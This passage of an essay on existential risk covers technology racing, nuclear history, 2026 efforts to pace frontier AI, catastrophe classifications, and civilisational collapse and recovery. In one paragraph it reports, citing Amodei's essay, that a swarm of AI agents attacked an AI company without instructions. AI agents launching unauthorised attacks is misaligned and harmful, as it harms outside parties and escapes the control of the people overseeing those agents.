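The physicist Michael Nielsen has questioned whether anyone can sort technologies in this way beforehand. One of his examples is work that makes AI systems follow their users' wishes. Researchers may do it for safety, but it also makes the systems better products, which attracts money and speeds up the development of more powerful systems. Similarly, a country that puts its missiles in hardened silos protects its ability to retaliate, but Bostrom notes that if it builds enough of them, it may also gain the power to destroy its rival's missiles in a first strike.

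Some protections can only be developed after the dangerous technology they guard against. For example, nobody can test a defence against a computer attack without understanding the attack. In such cases, delaying the technology would also delay the protection.

These doubts count against any attempt to label every invention safe or dangerous, but some cases are much clearer. Bostrom thinks researchers should not develop the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which might make nuclear energy slightly cheaper but could also make bombs considerably easier to build. Better monitoring of disease outbreaks, by contrast, would be useful against almost any pathogen. The principle is a reasonable guide to choices like these, but it helps much less with general-purpose technologies such as AI, which people can use for attack, for defence and for developing new means of both.

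### Nuclear weapons as a case of late protection

Nuclear weapons show what can happen when protection against a dangerous technology comes late. The American government started the Manhattan Project partly because of warnings from Szilard and Albert Einstein, and many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. Bostrom recounts that they kept working after Germany's defeat, and that the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945.

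At that point no treaty limited the new weapons and no international body inspected nuclear materials. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. Most of the lasting controls came only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The two governments set up a direct communications link in 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the first agreement to limit long-range missiles followed in 1972. Even then the arsenals kept growing, to a world total of about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

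Controls on nuclear weapons have had some success. Bostrom notes that no country has used one in war since Nagasaki and that only nine countries have them, partly thanks to treaties. But the world lived with nuclear weapons for more than two decades before most of these controls existed, and historians disagree about how much luck it took to survive that period.

The world survived the delay partly because nuclear bombs are hard to make. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and account for uranium, and few governments could afford a weapons programme in the 1940s. If Szilard's discovery had been as easy to use as Bostrom imagines, a treaty 23 years later would have been useless. Late protection can therefore be enough for a technology that is expensive and leaves physical traces, but the nuclear case is much weaker evidence that it would be enough for one that people can copy.

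### Why rivals may keep going when all would prefer to wait

Before the first nuclear test, Manhattan Project scientists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and needed ten more years to settle the matter. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that a 1 per cent risk would not have deterred Hitler.

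A simple game shows how this can happen. Two companies, A and B, are developing a powerful AI, and each can wait for better safeguards or race ahead. Success is worth 10 units, which the companies share equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets 9 and its rival gets 1. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if both wait, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do. The table gives the average result for each company, with A's first.

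| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 5, 5 | 0.8, 7.2 |
| **A races** | 7.2, 0.8 | 3, 3 |

If company B waits, company A gets 7.2 by racing and 5 by waiting. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0.8 by waiting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 3, though each would have got 5 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to wait will not solve it, because each company gains by breaking the promise. An outside authority would have to make racing less profitable.

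The companies' beliefs about the danger can change which choice is best. Suppose they think that racing alone carries a 50 per cent risk and that racing together carries 60 per cent. Racing alone is then worth only 4.5, so a company that is sure its rival will wait does better by waiting too. But if it expects its rival to race, it still does better by racing. The companies then need a way to check on each other, which is easier to arrange than a way to force each other to stop.

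The companies' choices also depend on how bad and how likely they think a catastrophe would be. In the first table, the end of the world counts as no worse than a failed product. If each company instead counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20 units, waiting becomes the better choice at the original risks, whatever the rival does. But a company that believes the risk is zero will race in every version. Agreeing on the danger may therefore be as important as agreeing on the rules.

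### Is rivalry the root of every risk?

Some writers think this kind of rivalry is the common cause of most of the dangers humanity faces. They call the present a "metacrisis", in which climate change, weapons, dangerous AI and failing institutions are symptoms of a deeper problem. The American social thinker Daniel Schmachtenberger, one of the best-known of them, argues that win-lose competition will destroy civilisation once technology becomes powerful enough. In his view, anyone who shows restraint loses to someone who does not, so each new technology creates another race.

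Schmachtenberger concludes that dealing with hazards one at a time cannot work for long, because the same rivalry will produce new ones and a remedy for one danger can make another worse. The Panopticon, for example, might prevent terrorism but lead to tyranny. He hopes for a future that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia, in which societies coordinate without being dominated by a central power.

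This view explains why a treaty that bans one weapon may simply move the competition to the next, which a list of separate hazards can miss. But the view fits some dangers better than others. Bostrom's "safe first strike" and "worse global warming" both arise from incentives that people could remove by cooperating. "Easy nukes" requires only a few hundred people who would each destroy a city, even if everyone else cooperates, and "surprising strangelets" could happen in a world without rivalry.

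The claim is also too general to guide action. It implies that people should reduce destructive competition, but not which competition to tackle first or how. Governments have contained some rivalries without changing the character of civilisation. In 1987, for example, they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and used trade restrictions and help for poorer countries to make the agreement attractive. Repeating that success requires knowing who gains from a particular race, who could check that others had stopped, and what a cheat would lose.

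### The attempts to slow AI in 2026

AI is the most prominent recent test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, without instructions to do so. He adopted the aim of "pacing the frontier", which is also the name of an open letter his essay links to.

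Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states. The first step addresses the problem of rivals who cannot check on each other, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

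Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon agreed that development of the most advanced AI needed pacing. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models in September while it improved their safety and security, and later said the decision had a "real competitive cost".

President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reported that he believes whoever wins with AI wins. His administration did reach an accord with leading AI companies on internal safety controls. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).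 The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These measures could make AI development more careful, but they don't limit its speed.

On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and controls on the pace of the most advanced models. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. He also wants the government to be able to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. According to the same report, large Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely.

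Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it to make the next one more capable, and that it has moved more than 100 employees to safety work.

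OpenAI's proposal covers how capable AI should become as well as how fast it should advance. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and society could raise the limits as confidence grew. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such thresholds may be difficult to enforce. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. UA.News also reports that OpenAI has not said what role governments should play.

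In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports many of these measures but doubts that they will be strong enough. A company could produce a risk assessment that satisfied the law but revealed little. He also reports that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their commercial secrets. If he is right, the evaluators cannot yet give rivals the assurance they would need to wait.

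An agreement between competing companies to slow down might count as an illegal cartel, according to UA.News, which says that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. A slowdown required by law would avoid this problem and also bind companies that did not want to wait.

### The case against slowing down

Not everyone who opposes a slowdown denies that AI is risky. Trump and his allies see AI mainly as a contest with China and believe that light regulation will keep the United States ahead (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). They regard the warnings from AI companies as exaggerated or self-serving. On this view, an American slowdown would leave the technology just as dangerous and give the advantage to a rival.

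Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wants the United States to move "as fast as we can" but says this does not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, reports that Huang puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, though weeks earlier he had said that laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements are compatible, since a company can lose control of a product without ending the world. But zero is a very strong claim about a technology changing so quickly, and Nvidia makes its money from the race to develop AI.

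The companies that want rules have interests too. In 2025 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted by UA.News, replies that businesses usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument about AI is taking place in public. This makes capture less likely but doesn't rule it out. Amodei says his rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he would let regulators decide which companies those are.

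Amodei opposes a complete pause. He argues that it would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, that it would deprive people of great benefits, and that companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can do this. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead over China is large enough to make the argument about authoritarian states less important.

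The size of that lead largely determines how much time American companies could take on their own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of such a lead. The extra year or two that he hopes to spend on safety would use up all of it, unless China slowed down too or the United States widened the gap. He is pursuing both. He wants safety talks with China and supports bills that would tighten American export controls on advanced chips.

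## What turns a global disaster into extinction or permanent collapse?

A dangerous technology that nobody slows or controls may cause a disaster, but even very large disasters usually stop far short of extinction. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions of people, yet it barely shows on a graph of world population. To end humanity's future, a disaster has to grow faster than people can contain it, and then either kill the last survivors or leave them permanently unable to rebuild. Researchers disagree most about this final stage, because nobody has ever seen it.

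### Kinds of failure

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted existential catastrophes into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a crunch, human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", his term for a civilisation of beings with abilities far beyond those of people today. A shriek produces a posthuman world that contains only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable, for example when a single enhanced mind imposes its preferences on everyone else. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things that made it worth having.

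This scheme had no category for a war that destroys civilisation and leaves survivors who dwindle for five centuries until the last one dies. Such an extinction is too slow for a bang, and it isn't a crunch, because human life does not continue. Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced the four categories with new ones based on technological maturity, the ideal that Cremer and Kemp dispute.

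| Class (2013) | What happens | Nearest class from 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, quickly or slowly | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity, because it collapses for good, stops advancing, or collapses again and again | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential and that nobody can correct | Shriek, and some whimpers |
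| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity in good condition and later loses its prospects | Whimper |

The second version covers slow extinction and makes clearer which judgements depend on values. Bostrom points out that the first two classes rest on facts alone, whereas the last two require a view about what is worth having. As in his earlier definition, "humanity" includes any intelligent life that began on Earth.

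A civilisation that kept collapsing and recovering would probably eventually either escape the pattern or die out. Bostrom explains that, for the cycle to continue for ever, its cause would have to be strong enough to destroy civilisation everywhere but too weak to kill everyone, and it would have to strike again each time, however much people had learned from the last collapse. If each cycle had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, the chance of ten more would be about 11 per cent.

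### From the first damage to the last survivor

Bostrom's classes describe how a catastrophe ends, but are little help in interrupting one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides the path to extinction into three stages and matches each with a defence. It uses "global catastrophe" for a disaster severe enough to threaten civilisation, a stricter test than severe harm worldwide.

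| Stage | Defence | How a disaster gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Prevention | It is natural, accidental, deliberate or unforeseen, or it arises because many people fail to cooperate or go to war |
| Scaling | Response | It is enormous from the start, grows in a few great leaps, or spreads step by step |
| Endgame | Resilience | It kills everyone directly, or it ruins the survivors' environment or destroys an ability they need |

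A disaster can kill everyone directly in three ways. It can be everywhere, like a poison spread through the atmosphere. It can travel with people, as an infection does. Or an intelligent enemy can hunt down the survivors. Hidden shelters offer less protection against such an enemy, because it may anticipate them.

Nuclear war could lead to extinction through these stages in different ways. In one example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, a faulty warning system leads a country to launch nuclear missiles, smoke darkens the sky, and humanity starves in the resulting nuclear winter. In another, a conventional war escalates until both sides use nuclear weapons. Some people survive but never rebuild, and a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided kills them. Better warning systems and stores of food would help in the first case, while diplomacy and preserved technical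 knowledge would help more in the second.

Extinction requires a disaster to get past all three defences, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the disaster happens within some period, such as a century, g is the chance that it then becomes a global catastrophe, and e is the chance that such a catastrophe leads to extinction. The figures below are invented to show how the formula works.

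| Change | c | g | e | Chance of extinction (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Halve c | 5% | 20% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Halve g | 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Halve e | 10% | 20% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Cut c by 2 percentage points | 8% | 20% | 5% | 0.08% |
| Cut e by 2 percentage points | 10% | 20% | 3% | 0.06% |

Halving any one factor halves the product if the other two stay the same. Cutting e by two percentage points reduces the product by two-fifths, but the same cut to c reduces it by only a fifth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given budget could halve each factor. For a large asteroid, g is close to 100 per cent and almost impossible to reduce, so they would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For most other hazards, they favour spending on all three defences because the cheapest improvements to each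 soon run out.

### When the defences fail together

The formula is correct whenever g and e are the chances in a world where the earlier defences have already failed. It gives the wrong answer when analysts treat the failures as independent. Bad relations between governments, for example, can make a disaster more likely, delay the response and prevent survivors from getting help.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that governments have an 80 per cent chance of cooperating over the coming century and a 20 per cent chance of being bitterly divided.

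| | Cooperative world (80%) | Divided world (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster happens (c) | 5% | 30% | 10% |
| It becomes a global catastrophe (g) | 10% | 60% | 20% |
| It leads to extinction (e) | 1.25% | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of extinction (p) | 0.006% | 3.6% | 0.725% |

The true chance of extinction here is 0.725 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the divided world. The averages of c, g and e are the same as in the earlier example, so multiplying them would again give 0.1 per cent, about a seventh of the true figure. The formula gives the right answer if g and e are estimated on the assumption that the first defence has already failed, which makes g 40 per cent and e about 18 per cent.

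This also changes the best policy. Halving the chance of a divided world, from 20 to 10 per cent, would roughly halve the risk of extinction, even if vaccines and shelters did not improve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such conditions risk factors, and give regional wars and bad global governance as examples. They leave open whether it is more effective to reduce risk factors or to work on particular hazards.

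One disaster can also weaken the defences against the next. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, in the deadliest accident in aviation history. A bomb at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and they crowded the parking areas, so pilots had to taxi on the runway used for take-off. Neither the bomb nor the crowding would have killed hundreds of people on its own. Similarly, people might survive a pandemic if they had working farms and factories, but the same pandemic might kill everyone left after a nuclear war.

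Defences can also interfere with one another. For instance, travel restrictions during a pandemic may slow the infection but delay research into a cure. A measure that halves one factor but raises another by half would reduce the risk by only a quarter.

### Weaknesses as well as hazards

Disaster researchers distinguish between hazard, vulnerability and exposure. A hazard is something that can do damage, vulnerability is a weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the extent to which people or the systems they need are in its path. Solar storms are the same hazard they were in prehistory, but society has become more vulnerable to them. Prehistoric storms harmed nobody on the ground. A great storm in 1859 disrupted telegraphs, and a similar one today could damage power grids that supply hospitals, water pumps and food shops.

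*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that research on existential risk concentrates too narrowly on preventing hazards. A "boring apocalypse" could come from ordinary weaknesses in institutions and technology, combined with events nobody would have considered existential. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) offers a more systematic way to look for such combinations. It classifies disasters by which critical systems they would damage, how the damage would spread around the world, and why people might fail to prevent or limit it. It lists 45 kinds of critical system so that researchers can find weak points that several hazards share.

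These approaches are useful because governments can often reduce a vulnerability without knowing which hazard will come. A store of food, for instance, helps after a volcanic eruption, a war or a crop disease. But almost anything can count as a vulnerability, so a long list does not show which ones could contribute to extinction. For example, a blackout may cause terrible suffering in a society that depends on electricity and still leave millions of survivors.

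The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to AI in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, in which a very powerful AI system abruptly destroys humanity or its prospects, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms build up and interact. For example, AI-generated falsehoods might weaken trust in elections, automated attacks might make networks less reliable, and mass surveillance might damage confidence in governments. None of these would threaten civilisation alone, but together they could leave it so fragile that a modest shock would cause permanent collapse.

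Ord, by contrast, treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh is right that his wording could lead people to overlook slow causes, but a slow decline may still contain a point after which recovery becomes impossible. Her accumulative case differs from gradual disempowerment, in which humans could lose their influence while the economy kept working. She explains how AI might make a collapse more likely, but accumulated damage is existential only if the survivors cannot repair it, and she does not show where that threshold lies for either of her routes to catastrophe.

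### How few people could start again?

A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000, and one that killed 99.9999 per cent would leave 8,200. Either group would be much larger than some populations that have survived. In 1790, nine British mutineers from the *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with eighteen Polynesians. By 1800, murder, drink and illness had left only one of the fifteen men alive, but the community had grown to nearly 200 people by 1856.

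A small population loses genetic variety through chance and inbreeding. Geneticists calculate the loss with the effective population size, N, which is usually smaller than the number of people because not everyone has the same number of children. After t generations, the share of the original variety that remains is:

(1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

If N stayed at 50, a population would keep about 82 per cent of its genetic variety after 20 generations, or roughly 500 years, compared with 98 per cent if N stayed at 500. A population that grew quickly would lose much less, because N would rise with each generation.

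There is no single minimum number of people needed for humanity to survive. Studies of crews for voyages to other stars give estimates ranging from 98 people, with careful planning of who has children with whom, to more than 40,000, a group large enough to withstand accidents and disease as well. But a thousand survivors in one fertile valley would have much better prospects than a larger number scattered across the planet. If 8,200 people were spread evenly over the world's land outside Antarctica, each would have about 16,000 square kilometres to themselves, and most would never meet.

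Scattered groups do have the advantage that a local accident cannot kill them all. If there were 100 groups and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be only about one in 38,000. But a shared cause could kill every group, just as it can defeat several defences at once. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that the whole planet stayed too dark for crops until everybody's food ran out, the overall chance of extinction would be at least 10 per cent.

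### Food and refuge

The world holds grain equal to less than four months of normal use. If harvests stopped everywhere and nobody found a substitute, most people would starve within a year or so, though they could stretch the supply by eating grain meant for animals. If only a tenth of the population survived, a four-month stock would last them 40 months. It would last a hundredth of the population 33 years, though much of the grain would spoil long before then. The grain would also have to be where the survivors were, and China alone holds about half of it.

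In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce suggested ways to feed people without normal harvests, such as growing mushrooms on dead trees, turning wood and leaves into edible sugar and protein, and raising bacteria on natural gas. Later research by Denkenberger and others added growing seaweed and moving hardy crops towards the equator. The chemistry is sound, and industry already makes some of these foods on a small scale. But several of the methods need factories, fuel and trade soon after a disaster that may have destroyed all three. They might prevent a famine from becoming a collapse, but they would do less for people who had already lost their industry.

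Islands are the most obvious refuges. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as places to survive a severe pandemic or a long loss of sunlight, and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highly. These countries can close their borders more easily than most, and they produce plenty of food or energy. But they import machinery, medicines and fuel, so even if their people survived, they might not be able to keep a modern economy going.

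Some researchers favour purpose-built shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the philosopher Karim Jebari's proposal for self-sufficient, continuously occupied underground refuges. They also cite Nick Beckstead, who doubts that new shelters would add much, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing bunkers already provide some protection. Some of these are better substitutes than others. A submarine crew is small and mostly male, and usually carries food for only a few months. An isolated people that already lives without industry might be much better prepared, but could not restart industrial civilisation by itself. A refuge meant for rebuilding would need enough people to found a population, as well as seeds, tools and instructions.

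### Could the survivors rebuild industry?

In a 2020 essay, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether civilisational collapse would directly lead to extinction. In her harshest case, about 800,000 people survive, with ruined infrastructure and a disrupted climate. She thought extinction within a few decades fairly unlikely even then, because many separate groups would have supplies to live on while they learned to produce food. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and expects civilisation to recover. Haydn Belfield, in *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023), also considers survival and recovery the more likely outcome.

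Their case is strongest for farming. People invented agriculture independently in several parts of the world, and survivors would start with maize, wheat and livestock that earlier generations spent thousands of years improving. They would also have books, metal tools and the knowledge that a different way of life is possible. Even if recovery took 10,000 years, natural hazards would probably not end the species in the meantime, since the risk over that period would be little more than 1 per cent even at the upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

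The evidence that survivors could industrialise again is weaker, because the first industrial revolution began in only one country and spread from there. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that a technological species gets a single chance on any planet, since it uses up the coal, oil and rich ores that a successor would need. Bostrom also warned that a collapsed society might be unable to recover without easily reached resources, though he thought preserved information could help. He considered a "crunch", in which humanity survives but its development is permanently blocked, much less likely than a "bang", or sudden extinction.

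Metals are probably the smaller problem. Cities contain enormous quantities of refined steel, copper and aluminium, which survivors could melt down more easily than they could extract metal from poor ores. Energy is harder to replace. Plenty of coal remains near the surface. A single open-cast mine in Wyoming produced more than 50 million tonnes in 2023, several times as much as Britain mined in 1800. But its operators use huge machines to clear deep layers of soil and rock first, and survivors would not have those machines. MacAskill regards the remaining easy coal as insurance for a future society, which he considers another reason to stop burning it.

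Survivors could also try to industrialise without fossil fuels. Ironmakers used charcoal before they used coal, and some Brazilian companies still do. Hundreds of thousands of vehicles in wartime Europe ran on gas made from wood. A society that remembered how generators work could draw power from rivers and wind. The science writer Lewis Dartnell, who has explored how people might restart civilisation, thinks this route is possible but much more difficult. Forests grow slowly and compete with farms for land, so such a society would probably be smaller and poorer for a long time.

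Other obstacles depend on what caused the collapse. Farming began only after the last ice age, when the climate became warmer and more stable, so a disaster that left the climate erratic for centuries could keep it from returning. If the cause was a weapon as simple as Bostrom's "easy nukes", a society that rebuilt would face the same danger again. Recovery therefore seems much more likely after a pandemic that left buildings and farmland intact than after a disaster that also ruined the climate. A single estimate for both cases leaves out most of what the optimists and pessimists disagree about.

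### What can past collapses tell us?

Earlier transitions sometimes went badly without ending the species. After farming spread through Europe, populations in several regions rose and then fell by perhaps 30 to 60 per cent. Many states broke up over the following millennia. Luke Kemp, the Cambridge researcher who wrote *Democratising Risk* with Cremer, looks for patterns in these failures in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). The book draws on more than 400 societies over 5,000 years.

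Kemp uses the term "Goliaths" for societies built on hierarchies in which some people dominate others and control their labour and energy. He argues that they first arose where rulers could seize storable crops such as grain, monopolise weapons, and prevent people from leaving. As elites take more of the wealth, they fight one another for position, ordinary people grow poorer, and the state becomes corrupt and rigid. Disaster researchers would call this inequality a vulnerability, because it allows a hazard such as a drought, invasion or epidemic to destroy a state that might once have survived it.

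Other research supports the idea that internal weakness contributes to collapse. Sabin Roman, who surveys theories of collapse in a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), concludes that even when a collapse has an external cause, a full explanation must include the social conditions that made it possible. In a study of 324 premodern states, Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues found that the risk of a state ending rose over its first two centuries and then levelled off. This fits the idea that states become more fragile with age, but it does not show that inequality is the reason.

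Kemp also argues that collapse often benefited ordinary people, who escaped taxes, conscription and forced labour. Skeletons suggest that many people became taller and healthier after the fall of the western Roman Empire, though this may be partly because so many others had died and left the survivors more land. The end of a state can also deprive people of trade and peace. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins has documented that after Rome's fall, good pottery and tiled roofs became rare in many places, and even cattle became smaller.

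Kemp expects a modern collapse to be harsher than ancient ones. Rulers fighting over the remains of a state could now use nuclear weapons instead of swords. Most Roman subjects already knew how to farm, while most people in rich countries depend on supply chains they could not replace. The climate changes that contributed to past collapses were also usually regional and smaller than the warming now possible. He considers self-destruction the most likely future for the present global system, although he thinks more equal and democratic societies could avoid it.

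This forecast goes beyond his historical evidence, because none of his past cases involved a worldwide industrial economy. Modern societies also have protections that ancient ones lacked, such as vaccines, weather forecasts and overseas food shipments. Earlier warnings have also been wrong. As Bostrom (2009) recalls, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted mass starvation within decades as the population grew.

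Past recoveries also give optimists only limited evidence that civilisation would recover from a global collapse, which would leave no unaffected society to share knowledge, sell seed or take in refugees. When the palace societies of Mycenaean Greece fell around 1200 BCE, the Greeks lost their writing system. They began to write again about four centuries later, after adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived. People fleeing a regional collapse could also move somewhere with food and a working government.

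Even if all sixty collapses had ended in recovery, the record would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, with a failure rate of almost 5 per cent. That calculation also assumes that the next collapse would resemble the previous sixty, and a worldwide one would not.

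## Could natural disasters, nuclear war or climate change end humanity?

*Homo sapiens* has survived asteroids, volcanoes and disease for at least 200,000 years, a much longer record than the few thousand years available for collapsed states. That survival limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be, which gives a baseline for judging the dangers people have created.

### What 200,000 years of survival can prove

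One way to estimate the natural risk would be to list every hazard and add up the chances, but nobody could be sure that the list was complete. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, avoid this problem by starting from the length of time people have survived. That figure reflects every natural hazard, including any that scientists have yet to discover. If the yearly risk of extinction, μ, has stayed constant, the chance of surviving for t years is:

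exp(−μt)

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10 per cent, so the true risk is probably below this figure too, though the evidence is much weaker. Counting from an earlier starting point gives tighter limits.

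| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10 per cent chance of surviving so long | Yearly risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early modern humans in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The figure of 1 in 870,000 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite comes from the bottom row. It needs some care, because several species of *Homo* did die out, including the Neanderthals. The long history of the genus shows only that some human lineage always survived, which is weaker evidence about the survival of any one species, including ours.

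These figures are all upper limits, not estimates, and a risk of zero would fit the record better than any of them. A 10 per cent chance of surviving at a given risk does not mean a 10 per cent chance that the risk is that high, because the latter also depends on how plausible that risk seemed before anyone looked at the record.

### Would survivors always find a long record?

A species can measure how long it has survived only if it is still alive. If developing science takes 200,000 years, every species that dates its own fossils will find a record at least that long, however dangerous its world has been. Its survival might therefore have been only luck. Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom examined this kind of bias in 2010 and called it the "anthropic shadow".

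Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that very dangerous worlds would usually produce observers with short histories. Suppose a species could develop science by chance in any year, with an average wait of a million years, but typically went extinct within a thousand. Nearly all such species would die before developing science. The few that succeeded would take about a thousand years on average, because the slower ones would already be dead. A species with a 200,000-year history can therefore still conclude that its world is fairly safe. In this model, allowing for the bias changes the strictest limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

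The reply fails if science always takes the same length of time to develop, because humanity's survival for exactly that long would then reveal nothing about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed timetable implausible. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be one in hundreds of millions. Anyone who accepts that much luck can hardly rule out that people might, with similar luck, have developed science much sooner.

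They also cite archaeological evidence that the pace of development varied a great deal. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This is modest support, because even the earliest of these communities were a very long way from science.

Other species provide better evidence, because we could study them whether or not they survived. The higher estimates of mammal extinction rates imply that a typical species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Palaeontologists have counted 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. These figures are all well within the limits inferred from human survival, so the anthropic shadow is probably not hiding a large natural risk.

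### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

An asteroid at least 1 kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 kilometres wide about once every 6 million. The smaller ones could do terrible damage, but impacts that throw up enough dust to disrupt photosynthesis worldwide probably happen only about once every 15 million years. The asteroid that hit when the dinosaurs died out, 66 million years ago, was about 10 kilometres wide.

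Asteroid impact is the natural hazard that people understand best. Astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95 per cent of nearby asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide, and Ord puts the chance of one hitting Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, although deflecting a large one would be far more difficult.

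Volcanoes are harder to forecast. Geologists used to think that eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happened about once every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 estimate put the interval at 17,000 years. At that rate, humanity would be very unlikely to have lasted so long if each of these eruptions could easily have killed everyone.

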